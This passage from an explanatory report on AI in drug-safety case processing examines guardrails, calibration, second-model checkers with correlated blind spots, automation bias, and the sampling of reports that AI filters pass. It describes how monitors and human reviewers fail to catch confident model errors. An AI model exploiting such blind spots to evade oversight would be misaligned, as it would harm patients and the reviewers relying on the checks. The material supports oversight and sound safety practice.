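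The same check works less well for reactions. The team compared reaction terms using MedDRA and found many unmatched terms even in the contractor's translations. Reporters often describe reactions in ordinary words, so a correct translation may contain a dictionary term where the original has none. A department that stopped every case with an unmatched reaction would stop many correct ones.

Hakim and colleagues give another reason to remove invented names automatically, even if a person will review the case. A reviewer who corrects a striking but false detail may later remember it as true.

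### Can uncertain words reveal errors?

The third guardrail uses the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next word, or part of a word, as it writes. At each step, it calculates the entropy of these probabilities (H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*), the same measure that Heckmann and colleagues applied to the experts' Naranjo answers. If one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.08. If two words each have 50%, it is 1. The software highlights the 10% of words with the highest entropy in a narrative, using stronger colours for the top 5% and the top 1%, so that a reviewer can check them first.

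The highlighting is relative, so it marks about 30 words in a 300-word narrative whether the translation is perfect or terrible. To compare whole cases, Hakim and colleagues averaged the entropy of all the words in each one. They expected more uncertainty in the worse translations, but cases that the experts judged clinically accurate tended to have higher entropy than inaccurate ones. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003 after correction for multiple tests). Cases without drug errors also tended to have higher entropy.

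The researchers suggest that the model may have been most confident in the cases it was most likely to get wrong. Two other explanations are possible. First, entropy measures uncertainty about wording as well as facts, so it is high when "recovered" and "resolved" are about equally likely, even if either word would be right. Second, repeated text is easy to predict, so it lowers the average entropy, and repeated information was a common fault in these translations.

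Suppose a department translates 1,000 reports, 100 of which contain an important error, and has time to check 300. If it chooses them at random, it will find about 30 of the errors. If it chooses the 300 with the highest uncertainty scores, but reports with errors tend to get lower scores, it might find only 15. The 700 unchecked reports would then contain the other 85 errors, a rate of about 12% compared with 10% under random selection, and the department would wrongly believe it had checked the riskiest reports.

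The department could not safely reverse the rule and check the most confident cases instead, because the pattern comes from one old model and one set of cases. Another model might behave differently. ALIGN's uncertainty scores, for example, did help people find wrong drug codes. ALIGN chose from a short list of codes, so its uncertainty was about which answer was right, not how to phrase it. A department has to test whether the score predicts errors for its own model and task before using it to decide what people read.

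### When does 99% mean 99%?

A confidence score is **calibrated** if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the answers with a stated confidence of 90%, about 90% should be correct. Testers check this by grouping answers by their stated confidence and comparing each group with the reference standard. Suppose a system judges whether 1,000 reports are serious:

| Stated confidence | Reports | Correct | Wrong |
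|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 736 (92%) | 64 |
| 80% | 150 | 117 (78%) | 33 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which weights each group's gap by the group's size:

calibration error = Σ (share of reports in the group × gap between confidence and accuracy)

Here it is 0.8 × 7 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 5.9 percentage points. This matters more than it sounds, because a department that trusted the 99% would expect 8 errors among the 800 most confident answers, and there are 64. If people read only the other 200 reports, they will miss more than half of the system's 117 errors.

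Well-calibrated confidence scores don't always help users find errors. A system that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. CIOMS accepts that confidence scores can be useful, provided they are validated and their meaning is explained to users.

Some systems score their confidence by answering the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree, which works even for models that don't reveal their word probabilities. But according to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), both this method and scores based on word probabilities fail when a model is confidently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors that a model repeats each time it answers a question. It tested four main types of error detector, including some that don't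 compare repeated answers, and all performed much worse on these errors. In the causality study by Ha and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts barely changed between runs, so repeating the question would have exposed few of its disagreements with the experts.

It also helps to know why a system is uncertain. Wu and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty caused by randomness in the data and uncertainty caused by limited knowledge. If two letters give conflicting dates for a patient's jaundice, a better model will not resolve the conflict, and the company has to ask the doctor. If the system has never processed a report about a new drug, an expert or more training data may help. A single score of 60% does not show which kind of uncertainty the department is dealing with.

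### Declining to answer

A system can abstain when its confidence is low and pass the report to a person. Testers then need two figures, the share of reports the system answers and the error rate among those answers. If the system in the example above abstains whenever its confidence is below 99%, it answers 800 reports and gets 64 wrong. Its error rate falls from 11.7% to 8%, and people have to process the other 200 reports. If its confidence scores were better, the same number of abstentions could lower the error rate much further, because more of the 117 errors would be among those 200.

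A model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain if it fills gaps with assumptions. Earlier examples include the FDA pilot, where a model judged cases that reviewers considered impossible to assess, and the hospital database test, where models answered questions that had no answer. *Confident but unsupported*, a 2026 audit of language models assessing liver injury caused by drugs, identifies two ways a model can go beyond its evidence. It can cite genuine records but overstate what they show, or treat a lack of evidence as reassuring. If a new blood-pressure tablet has no published cases of liver injury, that may only mean that few people have taken it.

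It is safer to base abstention on whether the record contains specific facts, as well as on the score. For example, ordinary software can reject a judgement about timing unless the record contains both the drug's start date and the reaction date. This would have prevented GPT-5.2 from awarding points for timing when the dates were missing.

### Looking things up and checking the format

Wu and colleagues list safeguards for generative models, including retrieval, limits on what the model can write, format checks, review that accounts for uncertainty, and human oversight. Their source is *Orchestrating generative AI in pharmacovigilance* by Ramcharran, Painter and colleagues (2025). Ramcharran and Painter also worked on the GSK guardrail study, so the two papers are not independent.

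Researchers most often discuss retrieval as a way to reduce hallucinations, according to *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review. Retrieval supplies the model with documents such as a drug's current labelling. None of the review's sources claimed that retrieval or any other technique eliminates hallucinations completely.

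*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, another 2026 article, warns that retrieval can add errors if the software selects irrelevant, outdated or biased documents. Suppose a company must report a case of liver injury within 15 days because the drug's US labelling does not mention that reaction. If the software retrieves the labelling of a similar drug that mentions it, the model may wrongly classify the reaction as already known and the report as not urgent. The model would quote its source accurately, so a reviewer who checked the quotation without checking which drug it described would find nothing wrong.

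Format checks compare the output with a schema, which lists the required fields and the values each can contain. They can reject an age of 670, a date field that contains "three weeks ago", or a reaction term that is not in MedDRA. They need little computing power and give the same result every time, but they accept any wrong value that has the right form, such as 13 March instead of 3 March. A schema that requires a date and does not allow "unknown" can also encourage the software to invent one.

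In a trial that CIOMS describes, a drug company had GPT-4 fill in a fixed template from source documents, and software then matched the answers to the permitted values. The company estimated that this saved about 20 minutes per case, or 39% of the time, but only four people took part in the comparison of working times. The average case had 69.4 data points, and people still had to correct 2.4 of them, or about 3.5%. That figure includes only the errors they noticed, so the real error rate may have been higher. The company kept a human check on every output.

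Guardrail results may not carry over to a new model. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a 2026 study of rule-based checks on clinical language models, points out that most safety tests cover one model used in one way. A department that replaces its model should therefore repeat the guardrail tests, even if it has not changed the guardrails.

### Asking a second model

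A second language model can compare an output with its source and look for errors that no dictionary or schema covers, such as a missing "never". It can do this for every report at little cost. CIOMS recommends using a strong model other than the one under evaluation.

Using a second model to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, two models with independent errors would match a third of the time when both are wrong. The paper found that models do share errors, and that they share more if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. It acknowledges that part of the overlap may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than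 others, but a drug safety department would still need the second model to catch those errors.

That finding suggests choosing a checker from another company. However, when *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers, judges from different companies made errors about as strongly correlated as those of judges from the same company. More accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors either. The two papers used different tasks and models, so a department would have to measure how much its own two models' errors overlap.

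Adding more judges helps less than it appears to. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence as *n* correlated ones:

equivalent number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges. A vote of eight to two would look decisive but provide little more evidence than the opinion of one or two judges.

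Even a different type of model may miss the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models that grade work against written criteria. The two types made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of the errors that one specialised model made with high confidence. Using the two types in sequence helped only slightly. None of these three papers tested drug safety reports.

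### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

The share of cases that are still wrong after a check is:

remaining errors = model's error rate × share of those errors that the checker misses

Suppose a company processes 600,000 report versions a year and its model makes an error in 1 of every 100. Of those 6,000 errors, a checker that misses 1 in 10 would leave 600 undetected, and one that misses half would leave 3,000.

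A drug safety department can easily overestimate how well checking software detects an AI model's errors. Suppose the department tests the software by inserting errors, such as invented drug names and impossible dates, into correct reports, and the software finds 90% of them. The model's own errors may be harder to find, because whatever led the model to produce a wrong answer may also lead the software to accept it. The test should therefore use errors that the model made and people found.

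A shared blind spot also limits the value of further checks. Suppose the checker always misses a share *s* of the model's errors, because it has the same weakness, and misses 10% of the others. Its overall miss rate is:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1

This equals 50% when *s* is about 44%. If a second checker has the same blind spot but is otherwise independent, it will reduce errors only from 1 in 200 cases to about 1 in 222. If neither checker had the blind spot, the second would reduce errors from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot could not bring the rate below about 1 in 225.

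Because real errors are rare, checkers also raise many false alarms. In this example, a checker that flags 5% of correct outputs would raise about five false alarms for every real error. The number of real errors that reviewers correct depends partly on how they respond to so many warnings.

### Which errors raise no alarm?

A department could combine all these guardrails and still miss the following errors:

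| Unflagged error | Example | Why the guardrails may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts, wrongly connected | The antibiotic's start date goes with the tablet | Both names and both dates match the source |
| A lost negation or qualification | "Never had liver disease" becomes "had liver disease" | The disease is in both texts, and the sentence reads naturally |
| A plausible wrong value | 13 March instead of 3 March | The date has the right format and order |
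| An omission outside the checklist | A summary leaves out previous jaundice | Summaries are meant to leave things out |
| An unsupported conclusion | "May be related" becomes "caused by" | The drug, the reaction and the citation are genuine |
| A repeated, confident error | The model codes a new syndrome as a rash every time | Confidence is high, and a second model may agree |
| An error in the source | The doctor wrote the wrong dose | The output matches the source |

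A second model may catch some of the errors in the first five rows, but how many depends on the pair of models. Dedicated rules could catch others. Hakim and colleagues suggest extending their list of never events to include misreading what happened when a patient stopped a drug or took it again. Their model made this error in 13 of the 210 cases, and it could hide a positive rechallenge. A rule to catch such errors would have to compare the order of events in the two texts, which is much harder than comparing two lists of names.

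All of these checks can also miss errors made at intake. If software files the Porto doctor's email as a product question, the guardrails will never process it, so they will record no failure.

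## Which AI errors do human reviewers catch, and which do they miss?

Drug safety departments rely on people to find the errors that guardrails miss, but CIOMS warns that human review alone does not guarantee accurate output. The number of errors reviewers find depends on where the department places them in the process and how they behave once they have learned that the software is usually right.

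### In the loop, on the loop and in command

CIOMS takes its three terms for human oversight from the European Commission's ethics guidelines on AI.

With a **human in the loop**, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. For example, the software might classify the Porto case as serious, and an assessor would confirm or change that classification before the report moves on.

With a **human on the loop**, people help design the system and then monitor it. Assessors might label the validation reports and later check a weekly sample of the software's outputs, while most reports go through without individual approval.

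A **human in command** decides whether, when and how to use the system. The head of drug safety might allow a seriousness filter for old drugs but forbid it for new ones.

A department can combine all three, and CIOMS notes that the boundaries between them vary by source. CIOMS expects some human oversight in every case. If nobody is in or on the loop, the department should justify this with a risk assessment and take other precautions.

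A person is "in the loop" if they are able to intervene, regardless of how often they do. For example, an assessor who approves 300 verdicts a day without opening any of the reports is still in the loop.

### What people can add

A reviewer can consult sources that the software did not use or could not reach. Each one exposes different errors:

| What the reviewer consults | Errors it can expose |
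|---|---|
| The AI's output alone | Contradictions, impossible dates, implausible doses |
| The original report | Invented drugs, a lost "never", swapped dates, omissions |
| The person who sent the report | The reporter's own mistakes, missing facts |
| Similar reports and medical knowledge | A new syndrome coded as several familiar complaints |

If the Porto doctor wrote the wrong dose, for example, rereading the email will not help, and someone has to call the doctor.

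Medical knowledge matters most when a reaction is new. *Trust but Verify* gives the example of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, and progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain disease. Experts attributed the disease to the drug after only a few cases because they knew that the disease was very rare, that natalizumab could plausibly suppress the immune system, and that the infectious agent that causes the disease was present.

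That kind of knowledge comes from experience, and automation may make it scarcer. CIOMS expects some traditional roles to disappear, which could leave departments with fewer and less experienced staff.

The table shows what a reviewer could find, but some of these checks take much longer than others. People defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education. Reviewers are therefore probably better at catching invented drugs, which they can find with a quick search of the email, than at catching omissions or facts that the software connected wrongly.

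### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the **low-prevalence effect**. In the best-known demonstration, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images of overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Researchers have since found the effect in searches for driving hazards, dangerous items in baggage and cancers, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

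Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer rare, at about 1% of all mammograms. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

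The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

A reviewer who misses more targets may have become worse at telling them apart from everything else, or may have started to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Researchers separate these two changes with a pair of formulas:

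sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of targets found, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A higher criterion means a stronger tendency to answer "nothing there". In the mammography study, the false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. The criterion was therefore about −0.3 in the laboratory and 0.2 in the clinic. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic (1.4, compared with 1.8 in the laboratory), but with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

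*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest summary of the research, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion (how much evidence people needed before reporting a target) rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity (how well they distinguished targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

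The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right. Safety reviewers rarely get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem they face. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead start to count more things as targets. A reviewer who rarely sees a real error might likewise start to "correct" harmless differences in wording. However, Caruso and colleagues found little sign of this reversal in visual searches.

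Attention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often the minds of 60 people wandered as they searched for rare or common targets, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. This matters in practice because a reviewer whose mind has wandered may not have taken in a doubtful passage, whereas one with a high criterion has at least considered it.

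*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a laboratory test of seven remedies for missing rare targets. Having two people search together did not solve the problem, and neither did making searchers slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

### Better software, rarer errors

If the low-prevalence effect applies to safety reports, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as the software improves. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors when 1 report in 10 contains one, and 30% when 1 in 100 does. For 10,000 reports, the results would be:

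| AI error rate | Errors made | Errors the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 |

The better software still leaves fewer errors, but a tenfold improvement in the AI reduces the final number only by about two-thirds.

Each type of error is rarer still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches to measure how well people find extremely rare items. In a game about spotting illegal items, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In drug safety, an AI system might make some kind of error in 1% of reports but drop the word "never" in only 0.05%. A reviewer who reads 50 reports a day would then receive one with a missing "never"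 about once every 40 working days.

All of these experiments used images, and reading a narrative is a different task. Tests of the low-prevalence effect in the review of safety reports are hard to find. CIOMS still takes the effect seriously and suggests special monitoring for systems that perform very well.

### What happens when the AI's advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The most direct way to measure it is to give people wrong advice on purpose.

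*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

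Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice containing errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. But no group worked without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from losing good advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

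Experience offers only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The suggested ratings supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

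| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other studies found smaller effects. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports that clinicians using AI support to diagnose autism were right in 62.5% of cases when the system's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot with mostly nurses, participants said they trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones, so a person's stated distrust is a poor guide to what they will approve. The paper contrasts its result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied on AI much less.

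Reviewers can also get wrong advice while looking for something rare. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports that software that marks possible cancers on mammograms helps people when it is accurate, but when it fails, people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms. In the experiment reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people who searched the image before seeing the software's marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. A reviewer who opens a drug safety report with the AI's codes already filled in is in a similar position to the people who saw the marks from the start.

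### When people reject correct output

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found that 10 described over-reliance or related biases, but it also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing a few errors. The trade magazine Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. One likely reason is that highly trained experts are especially inclined to override advice from software.

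A small rate of unnecessary corrections can cancel out the benefit of a review. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 10,000 reports and a reviewer fixes 70 of them. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 correct reports, that adds 99 new errors. The reports then contain 129 errors, 29 more than before the review. CIOMS therefore wants staff to challenge the system's output but also to accept that a surprising result may be correct. A department will not notice the errors its reviewers introduce if it counts only the ones they fix.

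### How far does this apply to safety reports?

The results probably apply best to causality assessment, which resembles diagnosis. In the FDA's pilot, the model was most overconfident about ambiguous cases, where a human assessor has the least basis for disagreeing with it.

They are less relevant to copied facts such as dates and drug names, because a reviewer can compare those with the original report. But this only helps if the reviewer opens the report, and the doctors in Pakistan had over 12 minutes for each case.

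The AI advice was wrong in half of the cases in the Pakistani trial's flawed set and in 30% of the mammograms after the first 10. A coding system good enough to use should be wrong far less often. Its reviewers would have less reason to become suspicious, so they might miss a larger share of its errors than the doctors did.

Direct evidence from drug safety is very limited. People worked with the AI in trials of the FDA's duplicate finder, the multi-agent system MARCA, and GPT-4 with a fixed template, but none of these trials measured how many AI errors the people missed. It is hard to find published experiments that give safety reviewers deliberately wrong output and count how much of it they catch.

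### Why FDA reviewers accepted one tool and resisted another

Reviewers can also decide not to use a tool. *Trust but Verify* compares two tools that the FDA developed with its safety reviewers' help. The reviewers welcomed the tool for finding duplicate reports but were sceptical of one that predicted whether a drug had caused the reaction.

To explain the difference, the article uses a well-known theory of how new ideas spread, called Diffusion of Innovations. Five of the theory's factors describe the innovation itself:

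| Factor | Duplicate finder | Causality program |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over the current method | Found duplicates that reviewers said they would have missed | Reviewers doubted it could match expert judgement |
| Fit with existing work | Returned results within minutes | Had no clear place in the workflow |
| Complexity | Compared many of the details reviewers already compare | Used some features reviewers do not use, and ignored outside medical knowledge |
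| Ease of trying it out | Reviewers tested it on their own cases for six months | Could rank reports, but reviewers still had to assess every one |
| Visible benefit | Reviewers could see the matching reports | One version only labelled reports "assessable" or "not assessable" |

A reviewer can check a suggested duplicate fairly easily by comparing the two reports. To check a causality verdict, the reviewer has to repeat the whole assessment, which removes most of the benefit of automating it. Reviewers also feared that the program would make them miss an important report by misclassifying it. They asked to see the components behind the final label instead of the label itself.

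FDA reviewers did not yet have a tool that automatically flagged whether a reaction was already in a drug's package insert. This made them more sceptical that a computer could handle the much harder question of what caused a reaction.

The theory fits these two tools, but other explanations are possible. The causality program's accuracy also seemed inadequate to the reviewers, and that alone might have led them to reject it. The article was written partly by FDA staff who had worked on the tools and applied the theory afterwards, so the theory has not been used to predict which tools reviewers will accept.

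Reviewers' acceptance of a tool also doesn't show that they catch its errors. The duplicate finder's average precision in the trial was only 67%, yet most reviewers had medium to high confidence in it. This may have been safe because, according to their comments, several reviewers still searched for duplicates themselves and used the program as a "second check". Doing both protects against automation bias but saves less time, and the protection would end if reviewers stopped doing their own search.

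### Do explanations help?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers catch more errors when the software explains its answers. In their randomised experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the other three received GPT-4's diagnosis in different formats. The researchers added no errors to GPT-4's diagnoses and did not correct its mistakes.

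| Format of the advice | Gain in accuracy over working alone | AI's own accuracy | Wrong AI diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first on the list | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

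Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare answer, as the last column shows. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The model was 80% accurate on 20 cases in the reasoning format, so that format's figure for wrong diagnoses comes from only four cases. The model also gave more correct diagnoses in this format than in the others. In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage, although another analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured it.

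The list of five diagnoses did worst, even though it resembles how doctors normally reason. More explanation can therefore make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. The 2026 review of medical education also found that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Explanations also take effort to read. Wu and colleagues note that methods for showing which inputs influenced a model's answer can increase clinicians' trust, but often add to their mental load and may not match the way experts reason. They cite two publications, from 2017 and 2021, for this. Experiments that measure the load on safety reviewers are hard to find, but the answer lengths in the radiology study allow a rough estimate of the extra reading time. Step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, and answers without the steps averaged 63. At 240 words a minute,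 the extra text would take about half a minute per report, or an hour and three-quarters for 200 reports.

A short warning may work better than a long explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues only together, so either one could account for the gain. The rating models may also recognise deliberate errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves, and if they shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light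 would be green.

For safety reports, the most useful explanation may be a link to the evidence. If the software highlights the sentence in the Porto email that gives the tablet's start date, the assessor can check the date in seconds. If it instead writes a paragraph explaining why the tablet is the probable cause, the assessor has to check each claim separately, and the paragraph can still leave out the antibiotic.

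## How can human checks find errors that raise no alarm?

Suppose a filter sorts safety reports into serious and non-serious, and experts read only the ones it labels serious. They will notice a mild rash that the filter labels serious, but they will never see a hospital stay that it labels non-serious. The department's records will therefore show many false alarms and no missed cases, however many the filter misses.

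*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on British radiology, describes the same problem. Hospitals normally audit X-ray reports for discrepancies, but they lose that check if software alone reports the normal images. The article proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software has passed as normal. Incident reports are unlikely to be enough, according to the article, because people report few problems with medical devices.

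### What inspectors found among rejected reports

Errors can accumulate among reports that nobody rereads, as an FDA inspection of Novo Nordisk's US company showed in early 2025. FDA's *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), a warning letter from March 2026, describes a report that a man taking semaglutide had died. The company had declared it invalid because it lacked a patient identifier, but the inspectors found one in the source documents. The company had also rejected a report of a disabling stroke in a person taking liraglutide, because the person reporting it thought the drug was not to blame. US rules require companies to report such events whether or not anyone blames the drug.

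Some reports were more than 800 days late, according to BioSpace's *Novo hit with FDA warning letter for unreported Ozempic safety signals*. Novo Nordisk (2026) responded that it had taken measures to address the FDA's observations and would continue to do so. PharmTech (2026) attributes the failures, which did not involve AI, to a conventional rule-based process that nobody monitored closely enough.

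Anyone who reopened the source documents could have found the missing identifier. The stroke would have been harder to catch because the company's written procedure told staff to exclude events that the reporter considered unrelated to the drug. A reviewer who followed the procedure would have approved the rejection. Software trained on the company's past decisions would probably have learned to reject such reports too, and a test against those decisions would have scored the rejections as correct. At least some reviewers therefore need to check reports against the law as well as the company's own procedures.

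### How many passed reports should people read?

The simplest remedy is to read a random sample of the reports that the filter has passed as non-serious. Suppose 0.2% of them are actually serious. The chance that a sample of *n* reports contains none of these errors is:

(1 − 0.002)ⁿ

At this error rate, a sample of 500 reports has a 37% chance of containing no errors. A department could easily read all 500, find nothing wrong and conclude that the filter is safe. It needs to read about 1,500 reports for a 95% chance of including at least one error.

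Reviewers also have to recognise the error when they read it. If *e* is the error rate and *d* is the share of errors that reviewers recognise, the sample size for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *e* × *d*)

With an error rate of 0.2% and reviewers who recognise 80% of errors, the department needs to review about 1,870 reports. That 80% may be optimistic, since the two Swedish assessors described earlier found 77% and 74% of the reports that their agency classed as serious.

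Having two people read each report can compensate for missed errors, but it takes more work than having one person read a larger sample. If the two readers missed errors independently, together they would recognise 96% of them, and the sample could shrink to about 1,560 reports. That would take 3,120 readings, compared with 1,870 for a single reader.

The department also has to decide how many errors it will tolerate in the sample. Suppose its limit for the filter's true error rate is 0.2% and reviewers recognise every error. If a single error in 1,500 reports counts as a failure, a filter with a true error rate of 0.05%, a quarter of the limit, will fail about half the time. If the department reads about 2,370 reports and allows one error, that filter will pass about two-thirds of the time, while a filter with an error rate of 0.2% will still pass only 5% of the time.

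A department that reads 30 passed reports a week needs almost a year to reach 1,500. If the filter passes 100,000 reports a year, it will have wrongly passed about 200 serious ones by then. Sudden failures are easier to find. If a software update raises the error rate to 2%, a sample of about 150 reports has a 95% chance of including an error.

The sample should cover everything that left the process unread, including reports that staff or software declared invalid and messages filed as product questions. Otherwise, if the intake software had misfiled the Porto doctor's email, the sample could never have included it.

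### Sampling the dangerous categories more heavily

Errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose that a department's past errors were concentrated in reports that were translated, came from patients or concerned new drugs:

| Group | Reports passed per year | Actually serious | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| All others | 95,000 | 100 | about 0.1% |

A random sample of 1,500 reports would contain about 3 errors. If the department instead took 1,000 reports from the high-risk group and 500 from the others, the sample would contain about 20 errors, and the department could learn much more about what goes wrong.

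To estimate the filter's error rate, the department then has to calculate the rate in each group separately and weight it by the group's share of all passed reports. The raw result would overstate the error rate, since twenty errors in 1,500 reports is 1.3%, while the true rate is 0.2%.

Sampling known risks more heavily leaves fewer checks for unknown ones. The 500 reports from the other group have a 59% chance of containing no errors, so the department would learn little about a new kind of error there. Relying only on the system's confidence scores to choose what people read is also a mistake, because reviewers would miss errors made with high confidence. Software in Canada's injury surveillance programme flags low-confidence codes for review and also selects coded cases at random for people to verify, according to *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP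 System* (2025).

### Hiding the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the label "non-serious" above a report may agree with it because of automation bias. The department can avoid this by showing the reviewer the original report without the label, then comparing the reviewer's answer with the label.

The department can also mix the sampled reports into the queue of reports that the filter labelled serious, which experts have to read anyway, and hide all the labels. Mixing should reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. A sample of 1,500 passed reports contains only about 3 serious ones, but if the department mixes it with 500 reports that the filter labelled serious, up to a quarter of the queue will be serious. Published tests of this arrangement on safety reports are hard to find.

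A disagreement between the AI and a human checker doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, because experts also make mistakes. Another expert who has seen neither answer should settle it. For causality assessment, the assessor can record a verdict before seeing the AI's, although the AI then saves no time on those cases.

### Planting errors to measure vigilance

If reviewers find no errors in a month, the system may have made none or the reviewers may have missed them. To find out which is more likely, a department can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. CIOMS suggests a similar exercise to combat complacency, in which staff assess simulated false positives in a training environment. A department worried about missed serious reports should also plant false negatives, such as a report of a hospital stay labelled non-serious.

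Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, and also find 8 real ones. The estimated number of real errors is:

real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught = 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10

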